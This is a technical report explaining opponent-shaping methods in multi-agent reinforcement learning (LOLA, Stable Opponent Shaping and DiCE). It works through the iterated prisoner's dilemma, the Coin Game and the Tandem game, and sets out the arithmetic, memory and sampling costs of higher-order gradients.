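# From LOLA to Advantage Alignment: higher-order gradients and first-order methods for agents that account for each other's learning

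## Why agents that learn together need to consider each other's learning

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent's rewards depend on the other agents' actions as well as its own. When one agent improves its behaviour, it therefore changes the problem the others face, and their behaviour shifts in response. The simplest kind of agent, a naive learner, does not account for this. It follows the gradient of its own return and treats the other agents as fixed.

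Opponent shaping is an alternative to naive learning in which an agent chooses its own policy partly for its effect on what the other agents learn. An "opponent" is any other learning agent in the game, whether or not its interests are opposed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) adopted this usage for convenience in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, which introduced LOLA, the method that began this line of work. They noted that most research on deep multi-agent learning dealt with teams that share one goal or with purely competitive games. The problems with naive learning are clearest in games between these two extremes, where the players' interests partly conflict.

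### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Foerster and colleagues used these payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

The agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever the opponent does. Two self-interested players therefore both defect in a single round and get −2 each, although they would have got −1 each if both had cooperated.

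This changes in the iterated game, where the players meet repeatedly and each can respond to what the other did before. Each player wants a high return, which is the sum of its rewards over time, with a reward t steps from now multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Foerster and colleagues set it to 0.96 for this game, so future rewards count for a lot.

Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated game, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever and average −1 per step. Neither gains by switching to permanent defection, which earns 0 once and −2 on every later step, for a discounted average of −1.92 at γ = 0.96. But two players that always defect are also in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. The repeated game has infinitely many equilibria,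 so it matters which one a learning process reaches.

Naive learners usually reach the bad one, and the payoffs show why. An agent's payoff in any round is −3, plus 2 if the opponent cooperates, plus 1 if the agent itself defects. Suppose the opponent reacts only to the agent's last move, and cooperates with probability p after cooperation and q after defection. Cooperating now costs the agent 1 point. In the next round it raises the chance of the opponent's cooperation by p − q, which is worth 2γ(p − q). Cooperation pays only if

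$$2\gamma\,(p-q) > 1,$$

so at γ = 0.96 the gap between p and q has to exceed about 0.52. Against tit-for-tat the gap is 1 and cooperation pays handsomely. A policy with random starting values rarely has a gap that large, so each naive learner finds that defection pays and drifts towards it. As p and q both fall towards zero, the gap closes, and after that neither agent has any reason to turn back.

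The naive gradient ignores how each agent's behavior affects what the other gains by defecting. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque et al., 2024) gives the example of two agents that begin by choosing at random. If one starts to defect more often after the other defects, defection becomes worth less to the other agent, which then learns to defect less. Similarly, answering cooperation with cooperation makes cooperation worth more to the other agent, which then learns to cooperate more. A naive learner may happen to reply in these ways, but its update doesn't account for how its replies change what the other agent learns.

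Experiments support this account. Over 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of naive learners ended at an average of −1.98 per step, almost exactly the payoff of permanent mutual defection, while pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned something like tit-for-tat. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, started their agents around even odds of cooperating and also saw naive learners mostly defect. Naive learners don't always end up defecting, though. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, point to work by Bertrand and colleagues on Q-learning, in which an agent learns the value of each action and picks among them. When such agents started with optimistic values and trained against copies of themselves, they found Pavlov, another strategy that can sustain cooperation. The claim that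 naive learners defect therefore applies to typical random starts, and other starting points or training arrangements can change the outcome.

### Five numbers that make a policy

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that fix those probabilities. In a neural network there may be thousands or millions of them, but the iterated prisoner's dilemma needs only five if each player remembers just the previous round. Such a memory-one policy consists of the probability of cooperating on the first move and after each of the four possible previous rounds:

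| Previous round (own move, opponent's move) | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| None (first move) | 1 | 0 |
| CC | 1 | 0 |
| CD | 0 | 0 |
| DC | 1 | 0 |
| DD | 0 | 0 |

Published plots often label the states for both players from the first player's perspective. In these plots, a second player using tit-for-tat cooperates after CD and defects after DC, which can look like a mistake.

One round of memory is less of a restriction than it sounds. Foerster and colleagues cite a proof by Press and Dyson that a player with a good memory-one strategy can effectively force the game to be played as a memory-one game. The restriction also makes the expected return computable without playing. If x and y are the two players' chances of cooperating after some round, the next round is CC with probability xy, CD with probability x(1 − y), and so on. Collect these probabilities for all four previous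 rounds in a matrix M, put the first-round probabilities in a vector p₀ and the agent's four payoffs in a vector r¹. The agent's expected return is then

$$V^1 = p_0^{\top}\,(I-\gamma M)^{-1}\,r^1 ,$$

where I is the identity matrix. This is an ordinary function of ten numbers, five from each player, and a computer can differentiate it exactly. That makes the game a convenient test bed, since any failure of a learning rule here comes from the rule itself and can't be blamed on noisy data.

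### How a policy learns from samples

Write θ¹ for the agent's parameters, θ² for the opponent's, and V¹(θ¹, θ²) for the agent's expected return. The gradient of V¹ with respect to θ¹ is the direction in parameter space along which the return rises fastest. A gradient step moves the parameters a short distance that way:

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2),$$

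with δ the step size. This is the whole of naive learning. The opponent's parameters θ² appear in the formula, but only as constants. (Letcher and colleagues write the same thing with losses to minimise instead of returns to maximise, so their signs are reversed and mutual cooperation has a loss of 1.)

In most games nobody can write V¹ down, and the agent has to estimate the gradient from play. The policy gradient makes that possible. Written out step by step, the form that Duque and colleagues use is

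$$\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 = \mathbb{E}\big[A^1_0 z_0+\gamma A^1_1 z_1+\gamma^2 A^1_2 z_2+\cdots\big],\qquad z_t=\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Here the subscripts give the time step, s is the state, a is the agent's action, and π¹ is the agent's policy. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over many games played with the current policies.

The factor z, the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled action, is the score. It gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The factor A¹ is the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the average from the same state. It equals Q¹(s, a, b) − V¹(s), where b is the opponent's action, Q¹ is the expected return given both players' actions, and V¹ is the expected return from the state before either player has acted. The formula therefore makes each action taken more likely if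 it did better than average and less likely if it did worse, in proportion to the difference.

A single round of the prisoner's dilemma illustrates the policy-gradient update. Both players cooperate with probability one half, and the agent's only parameter is its log-odds of cooperating. Cooperation earns −2 on average and defection −1, against an overall average of −1.5, so their advantages are −0.5 and +0.5. Their scores are +0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying each action's advantage by its score gives −0.25 for both actions, so the average is also −0.25. The update therefore lowers the parameter and makes cooperation less likely.

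The agent doesn't know the true averages, so it computes advantages from a critic, a learned estimate of a player's expected return. Measuring returns against an average leaves the gradient unchanged in expectation, because the scores in any state average to zero, and it makes the estimate much less noisy. Noise matters a good deal for opponent shaping because a naive learner estimates only one gradient from samples, while a LOLA agent must also estimate how its own parameters change the opponent's gradient.

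### The Coin Game

Results with five-number policies are weak evidence that a method works with neural networks, so most papers test this on the Coin Game, introduced by Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. A red player and a blue player move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses points. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that agents trained only on their own reward took coins of both colours, while agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards took only coins of their own colour.

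The Coin Game is harder than the matrix version because no single action counts as defection. An agent has to learn to walk to coins, tell their colours apart, and notice over several steps whether the other player is showing restraint. The policies are neural networks, and there is no formula for the return, so every gradient has to be estimated from samples.

Returns from different Coin Game papers should be compared with care because the stated penalty for losing a coin differs. It is 2 points in Lerer and Peysakhovich's original game, in the LOLA experiments, and in *JaxMARL* (2023), a software library of multi-agent environments. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), a study in which people played with artificial agents, also gives 2 points and treats this as the canonical rule. Duque and colleagues, however, state a penalty of 3 for their Coin Game.

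Raising the penalty for losing a coin to the other player from 2 points to 3 lowers the score for indiscriminate grabbing. Suppose both players grab everything and each collects one coin. Each gains 1 point, and half the time the other player's coin is one of its own colour. With a penalty of 2, the expected loss is 1 and the total is 0. With a penalty of 3, the expected loss is 1.5 and the total is −0.5. A score of zero therefore matches indiscriminate grabbing under one rule and beats it under the other, and an agent that fails to defend itself looks worse under the harsher penalty. The penalty doesn't affect fully cooperative play. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2022) gives the maximum score for such play as one third of a point per time step on a 3×3 grid. That score depends on the grid size (the original board was 5×5) and on the colour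 of the next coin, which is random in LOLA's version and matches the coin just taken in JaxMARL's. The share of coins that match the collector's colour is easier to compare between papers than raw points, although it too depends on the game's setup.

### Three meanings of "order"

The word "order" causes confusion in this literature because it has three unrelated meanings. It can mean the highest derivative an update requires. It can also mean the degree of a Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a function near a point. A degree-one expansion gives a straight line. Finally, it can mean the depth of an agent's beliefs about its opponent. A naive learner has depth zero, an agent that assumes its opponent is a naive learner has depth one, an agent that assumes its opponent is a depth-one agent has depth two, and so on.

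Foerster and colleagues called their basic method "first-order LOLA" because of its depth of belief, but it needs second derivatives. The agent computes the gradient step it expects its opponent to take, which requires one derivative, and then differentiates that step with respect to its own parameters, which requires another. The result is the mixed second derivative, a matrix that describes how one agent's parameters change the gradient the other agent follows. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) numbers the levels of belief the same way, with naive learning as level zero and LOLA as level one, but it also uses "order" in the terms "first-order Taylor LOLA" and "second-order derivatives".

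| Learning rule | Depth of belief | Taylor expansion | Highest derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 0 | none | first |
| LOLA as first published | 1 | degree one | second |
| "Exact LOLA" in Willi and colleagues | 1 | none | second |
| Second-order LOLA | 2 | degree one | third |

"Exact" also has two meanings. Willi and colleagues use it to mean that the agent skips the Taylor expansion, while Foerster and colleagues use it to mean that the agent calculates its derivatives from a formula instead of estimating them from samples. In this report, a first-order method is one whose policy update needs only first derivatives, because the order of the derivatives is what affects the amount of computation. First-order LOLA needs higher derivatives, so it is not a first-order method in this sense.

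### Shaping without the second derivative

Two further terms describe what can go wrong when agents shape each other. Consistency means that the update an agent assumes for its opponent is the update the opponent makes. A stable fixed point is a joint policy at which every player's own gradient is zero and near which the naive updates, to a first approximation, do not point away from it. Letcher and colleagues prefer stable fixed points to Nash equilibria as a target for learning, and they illustrate why with a small game in which one player controls x, the other controls y, and both want the product xy to be as low as possible. At x = y = 0 neither can improve alone, so the point is a Nash equilibrium. But if one moves up while the other moves down, both do better without limit, so no sensible learning rule should settle there. The point is not a stable fixed point. Naive learners can still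 fail to reach a point that is stable in this sense. If the second player instead wants xy to be as high as possible, the same point is a stable fixed point, but Letcher and colleagues show that naive learners spiral away from it at any step size.

Two LOLA agents each wrongly assume that the other is a naive learner, and their updates can push them away from a stable fixed point. LOLA also needs a lot of computation and memory because, as Aghajohari and colleagues point out, differentiating through an opponent's learning steps requires computing them one after another and storing a large record of the calculation. Still, LOLA agents learned to reciprocate where naive learners ended up defecting against each other, so it is clearly useful for agents to account for their influence on each other's learning.

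Later methods try to keep that influence over the opponent without differentiating through the opponent's learning. They raise the questions of whether this is possible and what the agent loses by doing it. An agent that no longer models a learning step still needs some way to predict how its behaviour will change the opponent's. It may base this prediction on long experience of opponents as they learn, or on an assumption about how they choose their actions, and either one can be wrong.

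## LOLA: differentiating through the opponent's next step

Where a naive learner follows the gradient of V¹(θ¹, θ²), a LOLA agent follows the gradient of its return against the opponent as the opponent will play after one more learning step:

$$V^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2+\Delta\theta^2),\qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

The formula for Δθ² treats the opponent as a naive learner. The look-ahead rate η is the learning rate the agent assumes for the opponent's step. V² depends on both players' parameters, and so does Δθ², so the agent can change the opponent's next step by changing θ¹.

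### From the objective to the update

Foerster and colleagues first simplify the objective. If the opponent's step is small, a degree-one Taylor expansion approximates the objective by

$$V^1+(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{\top}\,\Delta\theta^2,$$

where V¹ and its gradient are taken at the players' current parameters.

The last term compares the direction of the opponent's next step with the direction that would most help the agent. It is positive when the two directions broadly agree and negative when they conflict.

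Now put in the naive step for Δθ² and differentiate with respect to θ¹. Both factors in the last term depend on θ¹, so the product rule splits it in two:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1\;+\;\eta\underbrace{(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2}_{\text{shaping term}}\;+\;\eta\underbrace{(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2}_{\text{look-ahead term}}.$$

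The first factor of the shaping term, ∇θ²V¹, measures how the agent's return changes with the opponent's parameters. The second factor, the mixed second derivative of the opponent's return, measures how the agent's parameters affect the gradient that the opponent follows. Their product is the direction in which the agent should move to make the opponent's next step more favourable to the agent. The term is zero if the opponent's behaviour does not affect the agent's return, or if the agent does not affect what the opponent learns.

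The look-ahead term contains the opponent's gradient itself, ∇θ²V², and takes it as a forecast. It tells the agent how to adjust to a step that the opponent will take anyway. Foerster and colleagues dropped this term because they wanted to study shaping, and left its effects to later work. Their published update, with δ as the agent's own step size, is

$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2 .$$

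In 2010, before LOLA, Zhang and Lesser proposed the opposite approach, which keeps the look-ahead term and drops the shaping term. Letcher and colleagues named it LookAhead.

A cut-down prisoner's dilemma shows the difference between the two terms. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability c in every round, regardless of what came before. The agent cooperates with probability q after the opponent defects and q + g after the opponent cooperates, so g measures how strongly the agent reciprocates. With the payoffs from the previous section, and ignoring discounting, the average returns per round are

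$$V^1=-2+2c-q-gc,\qquad V^2=-2+2q+2gc-c .$$

At g = 0 and c = ½, the naive gradient with respect to g is −c = −½, because reciprocating means cooperating more often and the opponent does not yet give anything back. In the shaping term, one more unit of c is worth 2 points to the agent, and one more unit of g raises the opponent's gradient, 2g − 1, by 2. The product is 4, so a LOLA agent follows −½ + 4η and begins to reciprocate once η exceeds ⅛. The opponent starts learning to cooperate when g passes ½, because its gradient then becomes positive.

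The look-ahead term is also positive at the start, but because the opponent is about to cooperate less, so the agent will soon lose less by rewarding cooperation. The term equals 1 − 2g, which falls to zero at g = ½ and leaves only the loss from reciprocating. An agent that takes small steps with this term alone therefore never gets past the point where the opponent would begin to cooperate. LookAhead agents also mostly defected in Letcher and colleagues' runs of the full game, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so the cooperation among LOLA agents comes from the shaping term.

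When there is no formula for the return, the agent has to estimate the mixed second derivative from play. Foerster and colleagues derived

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r^2_t\Big(\sum_{l\le t}z^1_l\Big)\Big(\sum_{l\le t}z^2_l\Big)^{\top}\Big],$$

where the superscripts 1 and 2 denote the players and z is the score of an action. The formula weights each of the opponent's rewards by the scores of everything both players did up to that moment. It is correct on average, because the players draw their actions independently, but it is noisy.

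### What LOLA agents learned

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of identical learners on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with 50 runs for each learning rule. Some pairs used exact derivatives, while others estimated them from batches of 4,000 games, keeping both policies fixed during each batch.

| Learning rule | Probability of tit-for-tat | Return per step (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
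| Naive, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 (0.14) |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 (0.19) |
| Naive, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 (0.00) |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 (0.34) |

The percentages in the first column can't be a simple count of runs that ended in cooperation. If a fifth of the naive pairs had ended up cooperating, their average return would have been about −1.8, but it was −1.98, with no visible spread between runs when gradients were sampled. The returns are therefore safer evidence, and they leave little doubt about LOLA's result with exact gradients. With sampled gradients, LOLA's average return is still good but varies much more between runs.

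In a round-robin tournament against four older algorithms, two of them forms of Q-learning, exact LOLA earned the highest average return on the prisoner's dilemma. It ranked in the middle on iterated matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Against copies of itself in that game, exact LOLA reached the only equilibrium, a fair coin toss, with probability 98.8%, while naive learners never settled. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent accounts for both the immediate gain from exploiting a biased opponent and the greater exposure to the opponent's next learning step.

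Later work supports the result for small policies. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked existing methods against their published results before entering them in a new tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. They did not flag or exclude LOLA. The sampled version is more fragile. The official code for LOLA-DiCE, a later way of estimating the same derivatives, used a single random seed, and *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that other seeds gave very different performance.

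In the Coin Game, where the policies were recurrent neural networks, naive learners picked up coins indiscriminately. Over 10 training runs, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This figure is less reliable than those for the matrix game. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* warns against comparing its LOLA results with those of 2017, because the original Coin Game code contained bugs, one of which always gave ties to the red player. In the corrected game, LOLA agents quickly learned to defect.

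### When the agent can't see the opponent's parameters

So far the agent has been able to read θ² directly, which is unrealistic when the agents are competitors. Foerster and colleagues therefore also tested LOLA with opponent modelling. The agent records what the opponent does in each state and estimates θ² by looking for the parameters that make those actions most probable. It uses this estimate in place of θ² in the update, and keeps refitting it to recent play as the opponent changes.

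Opponent modelling removes only one of the agent's information requirements. As Lee and colleagues point out, LOLA with opponent modelling still uses the opponent's payoffs and assumes that the opponent makes a naive update. In the Coin Game, the share of collected coins that were the agent's own colour fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from collecting coins regardless of colour.

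Foerster and colleagues attribute this to the noise and bias that the fitted model adds to the gradient. They also note that many settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour, so the agent can't recover the opponent's true parameters from its actions. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* argues that this problem is more serious, because LOLA's update depends on how a policy is parameterised as well as on what the policy does. Two models that predict the opponent equally well can therefore produce different updates, and the agent can't find out which is right by collecting more data. The paper demonstrates this with two networks that have the same architecture and policy but different weights. After one LOLA step, their policies are clearly different.

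Even so, modelling the opponent can work in small games. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, LOLA with opponent modelling ranked second of nine methods in iterated prisoner's dilemma games against other methods. It did worse against copies of itself, scoring 0.43 on a scale where the best entrant scored 1 and the worst 0.

### Does it pay to reason one level deeper?

If LOLA gains by predicting a naive learner, another agent might gain by predicting LOLA. Foerster and colleagues tested such an agent, second-order LOLA, on the prisoner's dilemma with exact derivatives. The table shows each agent's return per step against two kinds of opponent.

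| Agent | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

An agent does best with ordinary LOLA whichever opponent it faces. A naive learner that switches to LOLA raises its return by 0.71 against another naive learner and by 0.50 against a LOLA agent. Switching to second-order LOLA instead gives a smaller gain and lowers a LOLA opponent's return from −1.04 to −1.14.

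In the first column, a LOLA agent earns −1.28 against a naive learner, which gets −1.54. Both do better than two naive learners would, but the LOLA agent gains more. It has learned to reciprocate because doing so raises its own return, and it will exploit an opponent where it can.

Foerster and colleagues concluded that there was no sign of an arms race towards ever higher orders. This is a fair reading of one game at one step size, but it does not cover opponents that search for weaknesses without using gradients, which they left to future work. It also does not show what happens when the levels continue indefinitely, a question that *COLA* takes up. In addition, every level looks only one step ahead. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists this among LOLA's main limits, along with the need to know the opponent's learning rule.

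### The Tandem game

LOLA's success in the prisoner's dilemma does not carry over to every game. Letcher and colleagues devised a simple one in which it makes both players worse off. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push on their pedals with forces x and y. Each wants to pedal forwards, but they waste effort if they push against each other. Written as losses to minimise, the game is

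$$L^1=(x+y)^2-2x,\qquad L^2=(x+y)^2-2y .$$

Whether learning stops depends only on the sum s = x + y. Each naive learner's gradient is 2s − 2, so both stop at s = 1, and every pair of forces with that sum is a stable fixed point. The players' losses add up to 2s² − 2s, which is 0 there.

Now let both players use exact LOLA, without the Taylor expansion, and a look-ahead rate of 0.1. The first player predicts that the second will change y by −0.1(2s − 2), which makes the predicted sum

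$$s'=s-0.2(s-1)=0.8s+0.2 .$$

The first player then minimises (s′)² − 2x. If it pushes harder by one unit, s′ rises by only 0.8, because it assumes that the other player will ease off by 0.2. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$2\times0.8\times s'-2=0,\qquad s'=1.25,\qquad s=\frac{1.25-0.2}{0.8}=1.3125 .$$

The same reasoning gives the same condition for the second player. The losses now add up to 2(1.3125)² − 2(1.3125), or about 0.82, compared with 0 for naive learners. At this resting point, each player predicts that the other will lower its parameter by 0.0625, but neither does. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

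The exact figure depends on the version of LOLA, but all of them overshoot:

| Method, look-ahead rate 0.1 | Resting value of x + y | Summed losses |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning or LookAhead | 1 | 0 |
| LOLA as published in 2017 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| Exact LOLA | 1.3125 | 0.82 |
| Taylor LOLA with the look-ahead term | 1.333 | 0.89 |

Letcher and colleagues used the last version, and in 300 training runs it ended at an average loss of 4/9 per player, as the formula predicts. A smaller look-ahead rate reduces the overshoot, but they don't consider this a remedy because the same number is also the agents' learning rate in their setting, so learning would become very slow.

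This happens because only one of the two added terms has to vanish at a fixed point. Each player's own gradient is zero there, so the look-ahead term, which contains the opponent's gradient, is zero too. But the shaping term contains the gradient of the agent's loss with respect to the opponent's parameters, which need not be zero. At s = 1, the first player's loss would still fall if the second pushed less, so the shaping term keeps changing the first player's parameters to encourage that.

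The two players in the Tandem game can do better together than at its fixed points. Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, point out that x = y = 0.25 gives each player a loss of −0.25. Leaving a stable fixed point can therefore be an improvement, but in this game LOLA leaves in the wrong direction.

### Stable Opponent Shaping

Letcher and colleagues responded with Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS. It keeps the look-ahead term and multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1:

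$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2+p\,\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2 .$$

At p = 0 this is LookAhead, and at p = 1 it is LOLA with both terms. Any fixed amount of shaping moves the resting point, so a constant p between 0 and 1 would not solve the problem. SOS therefore sets p at every step to the smaller of two limits.

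SOS limits p in two ways. The first limit depends on the direction of the shaping term. If the term points broadly the same way as the LookAhead step, p can stay at 1. If it opposes that step, SOS reduces p until shaping cancels at most a fraction a of the step, where a is fixed in advance. The second limit applies near a fixed point, once the length of the naive gradient drops below a threshold b. There, p can be no larger than the square of that length, so shaping fades out faster than the gradient does.

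The Tandem game is an example of the first limit. At s = 1.333 the LookAhead step and the shaping term are equal and opposite, so LOLA stops there. With a = 0.5, SOS halves the shaping term, so half of the LookAhead step remains and moves the players back towards s = 1. In 300 runs from random starts, Letcher and colleagues found that SOS always reached the correct resting points, with losses averaging 0.

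SOS has three proven properties when learning rates are small enough. It converges to a stable fixed point if it starts near one. If it converges, it converges to a fixed point of the game. From a random start, it almost surely avoids strict saddles, which are fixed points that naive learning moves away from along some direction. In the prisoner's dilemma, SOS agents mostly played tit-for-tat and matched LOLA's losses over 300 runs, so the added stability did not reduce cooperation there.

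The convergence proof for SOS requires the matrix of second derivatives to be invertible at the fixed point. The Tandem game doesn't meet this condition because its fixed points form a line, so the good result there rests on direct calculation and experiments. The proofs also assume that every player uses SOS, which computes p from all the players' gradients together. The restriction to small look-ahead rates matters too. Willi and colleagues proved that SOS diverges at any rate above 1 in the game from the previous section where one player wants xy low and the other wants it high. They also found that SOS players crash at high look-ahead rates in Chicken, a game in which each driver wants the other to swerve.

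Stability can even hinder cooperation, because a method that settles at stable fixed points may settle at poor ones. Letcher and colleagues chose a small b for the prisoner's dilemma to make this less likely. The right amount of shaping near a fixed point thus depends on whether the point is worth reaching, which the rule for p does not take into account.

SOS also keeps LOLA's assumption that the opponent is a naive learner, so when two SOS agents learn together, each predicts a step that the other generally does not take. Willi and colleagues describe SOS's changes to LOLA's update as "ad-hoc corrections".

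## What differentiating through a learning step costs

Stable Opponent Shaping changes how much of LOLA's shaping term an agent uses, but the agent still has to compute the term. Critics of LOLA often call this expensive, which can refer to at least five different burdens, and a method that reduces one can increase another.

| Cost | What it measures | Where it comes from in LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Calculations per update | The agent differentiates a gradient |
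| Memory | Intermediate results held at once | The agent keeps a record of each imagined learning step |
| Samples | Games needed for a usable estimate | The estimate multiplies two noisy sums |
| Information | What the agent must know about the opponent | The opponent's parameters, objective and learning rate |
| Depth of reasoning | Levels of belief about the opponent | Each extra level needs a higher derivative |

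### Arithmetic

LOLA's shaping term multiplies a vector, ∇θ²V¹, by a matrix, the mixed second derivative of V². If each player's policy has a million parameters, the matrix has 10¹² entries and would fill four terabytes at four bytes per entry. If LOLA agents had to build this matrix, they could not use large neural networks.

They don't have to, because the update needs only the product of the vector and the matrix. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, describe the standard shortcut, known as a Hessian-vector product (the Hessian is the matrix of a function's second derivatives). Hold the vector fixed and call it v. Then

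$$v^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2=\nabla_{\theta^1}\big(v^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2\big).$$

The expression in brackets is a single number. Automatic differentiation, which deep-learning software uses to compute gradients, works backwards through the calculation of a single number to find its derivative with respect to every parameter at once. This takes a small multiple of the computation in the original calculation. The bracketed expression takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient, so the whole product takes a small multiple of that, and the agent never stores the matrix.

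The cut-down prisoner's dilemma from the previous section illustrates the shortcut. The opponent's gradient is 2g − 1, and at g = 0 one more unit of the opponent's cooperation is worth v = 2 to the agent. The agent holds v fixed, so the bracket is 2(2g − 1) and its derivative with respect to g is 4, as before. But v varies with g as 2 − g, and the derivative of (2 − g)(2g − 1) at g = 0 is 5. The extra 1 is the look-ahead term, which the LOLA update leaves out.

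### Memory

To backpropagate through a calculation, the software needs its intermediate results. A naive learner stores these for one batch of games, and a LOLA agent also stores them for the calculation of the opponent's learning step. If the agent looks several steps ahead, each simulated step starts from the parameters produced by the previous one, so the agent has to keep the intermediate results of every step until it has backpropagated to the first. Memory use therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps.

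This limits how many games the agent can learn from. Suppose it imagines two opponent steps, using a batch of 2,000 games for each, and then plays a final batch of the same size against the updated opponent. It has to keep records of all 6,000 games. If those records fill the available memory, imagining four steps leaves room for only 1,200 games per batch. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* describes this trade-off in the Coin Game, where imagining more than four steps did not make cooperation more reliable. The paper suggests that the smaller batches may have made the estimates too noisy.

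### Samples

LOLA's estimate of the mixed second derivative multiplies each of the opponent's rewards by two sums of scores, one for each player's actions so far. This can make it noisier than the ordinary policy gradient, which multiplies each reward by only one such sum. For example, suppose each player has one parameter, and all the scores are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. After 16 steps, each sum has variance 16, and the product of the two has variance 16 × 16 = 256.

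Averaging over n games divides the variance by n, so the LOLA agent needs 16 times as many games to estimate this quantity with the same absolute accuracy. After 100 steps, it would need 100 times as many. Real scores are neither independent nor equal in size, but the calculation shows why longer games increase the variance of the second-derivative estimate more than that of the first.

In their LOLA experiments, Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 games even for policies with five parameters. They also wrote that the third-order terms in second-order LOLA are hard to estimate from sampled games because of their variance. A third derivative adds a third sum of scores, so the variance of the estimate grows roughly with the cube of the game's length.

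### DiCE

An estimate of a second derivative can also be wrong on average, and averaging over more games does not correct it. Automatic differentiation can only follow parameters that appear in a formula. A policy's parameters affect the return by changing which actions the player takes, but once the games are over, the rewards are plain numbers. Programmers usually get around this with a surrogate loss, a formula that multiplies the log-probability of each action by the rewards that followed and treats those rewards as constants. Differentiating it once gives the policy gradient, which is all a naive learner needs.

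A LOLA agent that differentiates the opponent's surrogate loss a second time gets the wrong answer. The first derivative, with respect to θ², contains the opponent's scores and constant rewards. The agent's parameters θ¹ appear in neither, so the derivative with respect to θ¹ is zero and the shaping term disappears.

Another option is to build a new surrogate loss from the first derivative and differentiate that. This gives the correct second derivative for LOLA because the rewards don't contain the players' parameters directly, but it fails in other cases. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which x is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. The payoff is 1 − θ if x = 1 and 1 + θ if x = 0, so the expected payoff is 1 + θ − 2θ². Its second derivative is −4, but applying the surrogate method twice gives −2.

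In this example, θ changes both the probability of each value of x and its payoff. The second derivative has two terms from the interaction of these effects, each equal to −2. The surrogate loss omits one of them because it treats the payoff as a constant in the term that accounts for the probability. From the third derivative onwards, this kind of error appears even when the payoffs don't depend on the parameters.

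DiCE repairs this with an operator that Foerster and colleagues call MagicBox. For a set W of random actions, it is

$$\square(W)=\exp\big(\tau-\bot(\tau)\big),\qquad \tau=\sum_{w\in W}\log p(w;\theta).$$

The symbol ⊥ leaves a quantity's value unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant when differentiating. The exponent is therefore zero, and the box always equals 1. Its derivative is the box times the sum of the actions' scores. Each differentiation brings out another sum of scores and leaves the box in place, so it can be differentiated again.

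The agent multiplies each reward by the box of all the actions that both players have taken so far:

$$J^2=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\square(a_{\le t},b_{\le t})\,r^2_t .$$

This expression evaluates to the return. Differentiating it with respect to θ² and then θ¹ multiplies each reward by both players' sums of scores, which gives LOLA's estimate of the mixed second derivative. In the example with the random number, the method gives the correct average, −4. Foerster and colleagues proved that DiCE gives the correct expected value for derivatives of any order.

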